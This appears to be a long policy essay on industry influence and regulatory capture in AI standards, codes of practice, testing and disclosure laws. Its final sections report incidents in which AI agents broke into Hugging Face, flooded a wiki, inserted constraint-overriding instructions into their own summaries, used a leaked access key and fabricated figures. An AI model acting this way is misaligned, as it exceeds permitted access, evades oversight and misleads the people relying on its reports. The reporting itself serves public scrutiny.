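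The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, but they cannot vote. The trade unions' representative receives about €366,000 a year and the consumers' about €1.37 million to cover standards in every field, not only AI. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

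These groups still have influence. The small-business organisation convenes the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts.

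The Commission is supposed to ensure that the process is balanced, but it told the ombudsman that it holds no record of the experts' employers. On the platform, Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each person. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have included different interests, so the Commission relies for evidence on the organisations it is monitoring. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the ombudsman's office announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness in the drafting.

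### A company-edited standard that the Commission rejected

JTC 21 could draw on an existing standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, published by ISO and IEC, the main global standards bodies. A Microsoft employee edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the matching European item. According to an expert active on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard under the Act.

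In the international standard, "risk" meant risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to someone's rights against its own lost profit. JTC 21's experts argued over the standard line by line for more than a year. The Commission also assessed it and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's duty on quality management. JTC 21 drafted a European standard instead.

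Carpenter and Moss would not count this as capture, because the push did not change policy. The evidence for the push comes from an unnamed expert, and a company that sells worldwide has a legitimate reason to want one standard everywhere. The episode is a better example of correction. Officials and independent experts could see what was wrong with the draft because the Act defined risk and they had time to compare the draft with that definition.

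The Commission has put more staff into this work than usual. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has clients in the industry and members on JTC 21, to assess some earlier standards, but it decided to assess the AI standards itself.

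The European Commission's review of AI standards has limits. The Commission believes it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements, and its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled international ones. Reviewers can find a mistaken definition fairly easily by reading the AI Act. A test that is slightly too easy is harder to detect because it does not contradict the Act, so someone would have to run it on real systems to discover the problem.

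### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk systems. For the general-purpose models that frontier developers train, the Act relies on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they meet their duties, but doing so does not give them a presumption of compliance.

The AI Office organised the drafting differently from JTC 21. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, were in charge of the text. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, but model providers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that the largest companies had enjoyed "structural advantages"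 from early on, as reported in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

The code's treatment of discrimination changed in a way developers would have welcomed. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks providers would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly restored what the third draft had removed.

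Lobbying could explain why the drafters took discrimination off the list, but so could the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The drafters might have removed discrimination for that reason even without lobbying. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to know what providers asked for in their workshops and when the chairs changed their minds.

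Bengio and a fellow chair, Nuria Oliver, had defended the first draft by arguing that the providers, most of them from outside Europe, would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they were "uniquely placed to address". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft later signed the code, but Meta refused, complaining that it went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal gives some support to the view that the code placed demands on developers, since a company of its size would probably have signed a code written to suit the whole industry.

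There may still be gaps between the code and the law. In February 2026 the ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act, and asked about energy consumption reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. In October the ombudsman closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy, and urged the Commission to meet the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

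The code requires developers of the most capable models to write a "Safety and Security Framework," one of its central ideas and one that began with companies. In 2023 Anthropic published a document of much the same kind, its "responsible scaling policy," which tied stricter safeguards to a model's performance on dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions.

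The resemblance alone does not show that companies steered the code. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), describes an intermediate step, the international commitments sixteen companies made in spring 2024 to set risk thresholds and to consider both internal and external tests. The chairs could have taken the idea from those commitments, or simply thought it a good one. They also required signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, which a purely voluntary policy does not do. Even so, the companies' approach may have narrowed what the chairs considered. Under such a framework, a developer still largely chooses its own thresholds and tests its own models against them.

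### From company reports to official drafts

Developers also write their own standards and offer them to governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that OpenAI helped found, has published a series of reports on how its members carry out their safety frameworks. In its report on outside testing, the forum says third-party assessors can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, apply their own methods, or add expertise the developer lacks.

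According to the report, repeating a test often reveals mistakes in the original, and a reviewer may find that an exam on biological weapons measures general knowledge of microbiology instead. But the report's qualifications matter if it becomes the basis for a rule. Developers use outsiders "where appropriate" and decide when and how deeply to involve them. Assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". The report also allows a developer's own staff to carry out the open-ended tests if they are independent enough of the team that did the first ones, so a regulator who copied that passage would let a company count an internal review as a robustness check.

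In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) sent comments to NIST, which was preparing a standard on testing and evaluating AI. The Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and recommended that NIST draw on "these and similar emerging practices", meaning mainly the Forum's own reports. It also suggested that NIST's draft go to the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

An international standard could then become a European one, because CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that favour reusing international standards. According to a December 2023 report, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions. A practice could therefore pass from a company to the Forum, then to NIST, the international committee and JTC 21, with each body starting from the previous one's text. The Forum proposed only the first part of this route, and its letter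 does not show that NIST accepted the advice. Even if a NIST draft matched the Forum's wording, both could have borrowed from independent evaluators such as METR, whose methods the Forum's reports discuss.

Some of the Forum's requests would make testing stricter. It wanted biologists and other specialists with laboratory experience to take part in assessments, and it wanted separate methods for testing a model and the finished product built on it. Its request to measure "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, could make testing stricter or weaker. The measure is sensible for a single model, but if every developer compares its product with rivals already on sale, each can report a small increase while the total danger keeps growing.

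OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these rest on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific, testable statement about a model that gives the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to try to break its safeguards and to check whether the evidence supports these arguments, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, adds that OpenAI will admit independent auditors to incident investigations.

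OpenAI goes further than the Forum's report, writing that access should allow assessors to challenge its assumptions and find risks that it missed, which would be difficult with only the minimum necessary information. Its terms for publication are weaker. A developer would get time to fix problems before the findings came out and could ask for redactions. Computer security researchers commonly, and reasonably, give companies time to repair a flaw before publishing, because criminals could use the report to exploit it. But when the company proposes the redactions, readers need some way to tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

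A week later OpenAI signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside audits. The overlap with OpenAI's principles is again weak evidence of the company's influence, because five other companies signed the accord and the idea of an outside auditor is much older than either text. The accord does not specify how much access an auditor should have, who may redact a report or how long a company may withhold it. OpenAI's document covers these points, and whoever writes the detailed rules could adopt its answers.

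OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, which will translate international standards into practical criteria for assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. OpenAI also takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI and in NIST's AI consortium. It could therefore help write a standard, the criteria for checking compliance with it, and the terms on which assessors get access. Appia plans to publish its specifications openly, so outsiders will at least be able to read and criticise them.

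### The case for letting companies draft

Officials involve companies in drafting standards because they need the companies' knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so an outsider can specify a reasonable test for it. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developers may not know in advance what it can do. Someone who has never worked with such a model could easily write a test that can't be run, or one that the model fails only because the tester used it badly.

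The Commission makes a similar argument about JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Those companies have to apply the standards, and if a requirement does not fit the way they build products, they are likely to produce paperwork instead of safer systems. This is a good reason to include them on the committee, but a weaker reason to keep their names secret. The Commission's main objection to publishing the names was the possible effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

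Companies can also contribute what they know without controlling the text. Paskov and colleagues proposed that vetted independent researchers maintain the EU's standards for evaluating general-purpose models, within the AI Act's scientific panel or under its advisory forum. Providers would commit to supporting them. The researchers would revise the standards often, because a fixed test becomes less useful as models improve or its questions leak into training data.

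A developer's own safety tests can miss risks. For example, Meta tested its Llama 3 model by measuring how often it complied with harmful requests, but did not account for users who remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, which is cheap. Outsiders could demonstrate the problem without Meta's help because Llama 3 is an open model.

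## How capture is measured and what would prove it

Outsiders could show that Meta's test for Llama 3 missed a risk, but it is much harder to prove that a regulator uses a weak test because a company steered it towards that choice. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate industry action behind the shift. They compare weaker evidence to neighbours hearing a father and son argue bitterly a few days before the father was murdered, which gives detectives reason to suspect the son but is not enough on its own to convict him.

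### Three things to prove

The account of the public interest has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Safe AI" is too vague, since almost anyone could claim to serve it. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Europe has such a benchmark in the AI Act, whose definition of risk helped officials see what was wrong with the international management standard. The US Commerce Department's centre tests models under voluntary agreements, which include no comparable benchmark.

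Specialists do not agree on a benchmark either. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. An expert who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about fairness could disagree about whether the same rule had moved away from the public interest.

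To show that an industry shifted a policy, an investigator needs to know what the policy would have been without the industry's influence. Stigler recommended working out a law's purpose from who gained and who lost, but nearly every law benefits someone, whether or not they influenced it. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist W. Kip Viscusi for a similar inference about American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and Viscusi presumed that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. The rule could also have survived because of inertia, public support or the many obstacles to changing American law.

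Claims of capture often lack evidence of what the industry did to bring it about. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would grow more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly quoted his letter as evidence of capture. It proves that a lawyer with a possible interest in the matter predicted capture, but not that capture took place.

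In another supposed classic case of capture, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a fresh look at the history found no sign that broadcasters exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls the evidentiary standards of the capture literature "rather low" because a decision that matches an industry's wishes may also suit the public.

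Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Governments often can't wait for better evidence as historians can, so the proof they need should depend on what they plan to do. A reasonable suspicion is enough for a regulator to repeat a test with questions that the developer did not write, but it would be reckless to abolish the regulator on the same suspicion.

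### When the industry shaped the measure of risk

All three requirements are harder to meet in recursive capture, because the industry helped create the measures that investigators use. For example, a ministry might define an acceptable model as one that scores below a threshold on a developer's biological-weapons test. Anyone who accepts that definition of the public interest also accepts whatever the test misses. If this is the ministry's first test, there is no earlier policy that it moved away from, and its files will show officials faithfully following the evidence.

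The developer supplied the test openly, but its intent is hard to determine. Its engineers may have chosen the questions years earlier, with no thought of regulation. If they left out a question because the answer would have been inconvenient, the only record of that is probably inside the company.

A biased measure can even reverse the apparent remedy. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak from strong capture with a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs and C the loss due to capture. Setting their cut-off at zero, the captured rule is still worth having if

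B − K − C > 0.

Capture is then weak; if the result is negative, it is strong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would prevent harm worth 100 at a cost of 40, but industry pressure has weakened it so that it prevents harm worth only 70 at the same cost. The public still gains 30, so capture is weak and the sensible response is to restore the missing protection. Now suppose the official test detects only half of the danger. The full rule then appears to prevent harm worth 50, and the weakened rule 35. Capture appears to have reduced the public's gain by 15 instead of 30, and the weakened rule appears to cost 5 more than the harm it prevents. Officials who trusted the test would underestimate the damage from industry influence and might repeal a rule that was doing some good.

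### Counting mechanisms in news reports

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, May 2026) catalogues 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, in five categories: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying; conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door; market influence, such as setting standards through a consortium; evasion of the law; and influence over knowledge and public debate. It records 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

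The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 that they had shared in a private forum. To find the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only articles from Reuters, which had ranked highest in an analysis of news sites' reliability, filtered these by title, and sampled the 75 from the 181 that remained.

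Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is hard with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but the lack of any overlap on 35 articles suggests that even trained readers with a shared codebook often disagree about what counts as capture.

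The pairs then discussed their differences and settled on a final set of labels, dropping any they could not agree on. Some disagreements came from oversights and others from unclear definitions. One reader had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. Such discussion corrects mistakes, but it can't show whether a different pair of readers would have reached the same result.

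The two samples produced very different pictures:

| | Hand-collected articles | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with the revolving door | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 hand-collected articles and two of the 75 from Reuters. The combined figure of 12% depends on the mix of sources, and with equal numbers from each it would have been about 21%. Neither sample shows how often AI companies lobby. The team chose articles about capture for the hand-collected set, and people looking for such articles will naturally save stories about lobbying. A news agency covering a summit mostly reports speeches and announcements, and companies do much of their lobbying where reporters cannot see it.

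The catalogue also covers conduct that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture. Evasion of the law was among the most common categories, but a company that ignores copyright or privacy law has not necessarily changed the law or persuaded anyone to stop enforcing it. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they present the findings as showing "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. The catalogue is more useful as a list of places to investigate than as a measure of capture.

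### What experts report and what companies submit

Wei and colleagues asked their experts how the industry was trying to influence American policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. The status that officials grant to technical experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Only one expert mentioned the flood of submissions that Wagner described at the Environmental Protection Agency.

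Agenda-setting could include choosing how harm is measured. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, although it covered only a small part of the problems. A company judged by that measure could improve its score while the larger problems remained.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. These views are dated, because the interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the first American testing agreements and before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The researchers also excluded anyone then working for a developer of such models, which avoided a conflict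 of interest but meant they did not interview the people most likely to know what companies had asked for.

Written submissions are evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Of 13,698 comments, it kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

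The researchers found that, in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, while trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms. This suggests that companies may leave formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

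Businesses also did not cite their own work unusually often. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 accounted for 55% of all such citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture, and that any risk may come from a few organisations of several kinds.

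The results count against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with footnotes, but they do not refute Wagner, whose concern was the volume of material. The study compared comments of equal length and excluded supplementary attachments, which removed much of the volume she had described. A developer may also cite few sources because the most important facts are its own unpublished test results. The study does not examine whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the proposals have not yet led to one.

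### Tracing a decision to its cause

Researchers can get closer to measuring influence by comparing a draft rule, the changes each commenter requested and the final rule to see whose requests the agency adopted. Tran and colleagues summarise earlier studies that did this, including findings by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-funded groups' comments only to reject them, which Love attributes to a wish to build a record that would stand up in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore exaggerate the company's influence.

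For AI standards, the best textual evidence would be a distinctive feature, such as an odd definition or a mistake, that appeared in a company's document and later in an official one. Shared wording is weaker evidence because both texts may have borrowed from a third, as those of the Frontier Model Forum and NIST might. Even proven copying would show only where the words came from, since the regulator may have copied them because they were right. A comparison that starts with the first public draft will also miss any influence companies had before it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought this early stage could be the most important because it sets the framing of the law.

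Meeting records can fill part of that gap where disclosure laws make them available. According to the same interviews, the AI industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it does not show what anyone asked for or whether they got it.

The dates of lobbying contacts are more informative than their total number. If notes showed that providers had asked in a workshop for the EU's code of practice to make discrimination an optional risk, and that the chairs changed the text the following week, lobbying would become a more convincing explanation for the change. It would become much less convincing if the chairs had decided on the change before the workshop.

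Neither method can show what would have happened without the industry, but a natural experiment sometimes can. Researchers look for an event that changes one influence on a regulator and leaves the others roughly the same. They then compare decisions before and after the event, or between places it affected and places it didn't. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who analysed how American mine-safety regulators responded to accidents. They found that political appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement beyond the industry's influence. Someone who looked only at the mining companies could have attributed decisions to their influence that were due more to a change of political leadership.

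In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand access from developers, which creates a possible natural experiment. If its evaluations started to find dangers that voluntary testing had missed, relying on voluntary access might have been hiding them. But models are changing quickly, and newer ones may simply be more dangerous. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the office and a body that relies on voluntary access test the same version of a model.

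Independent experts could also check whether errors in official tests tend to understate or overstate a model's danger. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least nine out of ten would understate it is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Finding nine such errors out of ten would still not implicate the developer, because evaluators also understate a model's danger when they fail to bring out everything it can do. The experts would have to compare tests that developers helped design with tests of similar models that developers did not help design. If a larger share of the errors understated danger in the tests developers helped design, that would be evidence of a shift in the industry's favour, although it would not prove intent.

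Carpenter complained in his ProMarket article that there were no agreed warning signs of capture and too few qualified people who could apply them without bias. He was wary even of universities, which increasingly depend on companies and governments for money. He suggested an executive order that would set out clear criteria, reasoning that officials pay attention to whatever reviewers measure. In AI, those criteria would need to cover where a regulator's tests came from. Otherwise, an agency could score well while using a developer's test that nobody had checked.

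### Capture claims as an argument against regulation

Much of what people call capture may be ordinary influence, some of it useful. Reiss (2012) argues that scholars should stop "name calling" and find out when close relationships between industry and regulators serve the public interest and when they undermine it. Industry can, for example, help an agency avoid unintended consequences. In a theoretical analysis cited by Moss and Carpenter, Nolan McCarty considers fields so complex that regulators must get specialised information from companies. The resulting rules may favour the industry even if the regulator is doing its best for the public, and they may still be better than a ban or no regulation.

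This is a serious objection to many claims about AI. Dickinson lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all of them. But they are risk factors, and if they counted as proof, every AI regulator would count as captured. McCarty's argument does not justify every regulator's dependence on industry either, because it compares that dependence with banning an activity or leaving it unregulated, and a government may also be able to pay for its own expertise.

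People who lose a policy dispute have a reason to question how it was decided. Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, based on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, that losers are more likely than winners to call the process captured. Losers may still be right, but the finding is a reason to ask for the same evidence from disappointed companies and campaign groups.

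Companies can use accusations of capture to resist rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate warnings about capture in AI are sincere, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. The firm announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it called "misguided regulatory policy".

The tactic has worked in other industries. Adler (2021), in *Framing disruption*, studied how talk of regulatory capture helped make the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry seem legitimate. Carpenter and Moss give a larger example. In 2002 the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues treated the regulation of new businesses as serving either the public or insiders, which left no room for a rule that was partly captured but still worth keeping. They concluded from international data that strict rules brought no visible social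 benefits. Djankov and others at the World Bank then built a programme that encouraged governments around the world to loosen such rules.

Weakening a safety rule in the name of fighting capture can itself be corrosive capture if the regulated companies caused the change at the public's expense. People who claim that developers wrote an AI safety rule to shut out competitors should therefore have to produce the same evidence as people who claim that developers weakened it. Both should have to show what the rule would otherwise have required, what the developers asked for, and why the difference harms the public.

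## What disclosure rules reveal and what they miss

It takes records to prove what developers asked for and what a rule would have required if they hadn't asked. Model disclosure laws make developers publish or report facts about their systems, such as test results and accidents. Influence disclosure laws cover dealings between companies and officials, through lobbying registers, meeting logs and rights to request documents. Legislatures designed model disclosure laws to manage dangerous AI, so these laws can expose capture only indirectly, by showing that an official test or rule missed something.

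### What developers must report about their models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
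|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Published | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Summary of training data |
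| Sent to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a statement of ownership | Technical documents on request; incident reports |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; national authorities also receive incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

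Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the ten topics a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the use of "industry-consensus best practices". California Assembly staff noted in their analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could therefore choose a weak test and comply by describing it accurately.

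California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it wrote, and the developer must publish any material change to that framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore find out when a company loosened a threshold and whether an official standard later moved the same way. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since vague promises are harder to break.

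When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how extensively outside evaluators took part. It does not have to say who designed the tests or whether the evaluators thought them adequate, the two things an investigator of recursive capture would most want to know. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years, but it does not need an official's approval before redacting.

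California's fines are small for large developers. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 3%. Only California's attorney general can sue for the state's fines.

New York's rules are stricter than California's in several respects. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. In California a large developer can set its own reasonable schedule for reporting risks from internal use, but in New York the new office must agree to the schedule. The office can also write rules that require further information after an incident.

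Large developers must tell the office who owns them. A private company must name everyone who holds at least 5%, or has held that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more, and many have no such holder, so their disclosures may reveal little about their investors. The developers also share the office's running costs. Kwak's example of the Office of Thrift Supervision shows how fees can tempt a regulator to please the companies it oversees, but New York sets these charges by law, and a developer cannot avoid them by choosing another regulator.

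The EU's disclosure rules give the regulator more information than they give the public. A provider's technical documentation describes how it trained and tested a model, but the AI Office sees this only on request. Signatories of the code of practice send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, but they publish summaries of these only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore examine a developer's reasoning in detail, while outsiders have little information with which to check the office's work.

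OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four dangers as the EU code and uses California's term "critical safety incident". A company's document can resemble a law because the company is complying with that law, so investigators looking for signs of influence need to check which text came first.

### Amendments and federal opposition

New York's law changed considerably before it took effect. The governor signed the original in December 2025, after negotiating with lawmakers over later amendments, and signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendments brought the law closer to California's and added the thresholds for computing power and revenue. The published texts show these changes but don't identify who asked for them.

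Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California weakened SB 53 by giving up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against the bill. That order of events fits corrosive capture but does not prove it. California has since added other AI laws, and the most discussed bills of its 2026 session, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state framework for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

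President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Birhane and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they describe it as banning state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would need Congress or a court. California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November 2026.

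Both states also let their offices accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each incident report. California's law does not require this, so its office could fail to learn of incidents that developers reported only to the federal government.

### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has occurred. The only category that requires no such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

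The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so any duty to report it in California probably depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in this sense. A separate incident fits the definitions even less well. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki posts were not clearly either. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

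OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September and disclosed six more incidents. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. The company also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

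*"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes six incidents, all involving unreleased models or training runs. One model added unauthorised instructions to summaries of its own work, including some that told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model, while looking for company earnings, used an access key that someone had accidentally left on a public website. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up.

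The public would probably not have learned of any of these cases through SB 53. OpenAI's framework fills this gap and provides for outside auditors in more complex cases. But OpenAI decides what to investigate and publish, and no law penalises it for leaving something out. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such disclosures were good but depended only on the companies' "goodwill".

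An incident can expose a captured test by contradicting its result. Suppose a state relies on a developer's test showing that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and the model later does so. The agency that receives the incident report can compare it with the test result, but outsiders usually can't. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that legislators may receive redacted copies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised, combined information. If the agency itself had trusted the bad test, it might be the only public body with enough detail to notice the mistake.

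Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the law, the office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The office therefore need not review the reports that are more likely to contain evidence a developer did not select.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53 led by Scott Singer, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before governments decide on stricter rules. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on public bodies to verify their claims. The review also calls for stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports. An initial report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved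 internal use of a model. Officials will struggle to verify companies' claims if they have to start with so little information.

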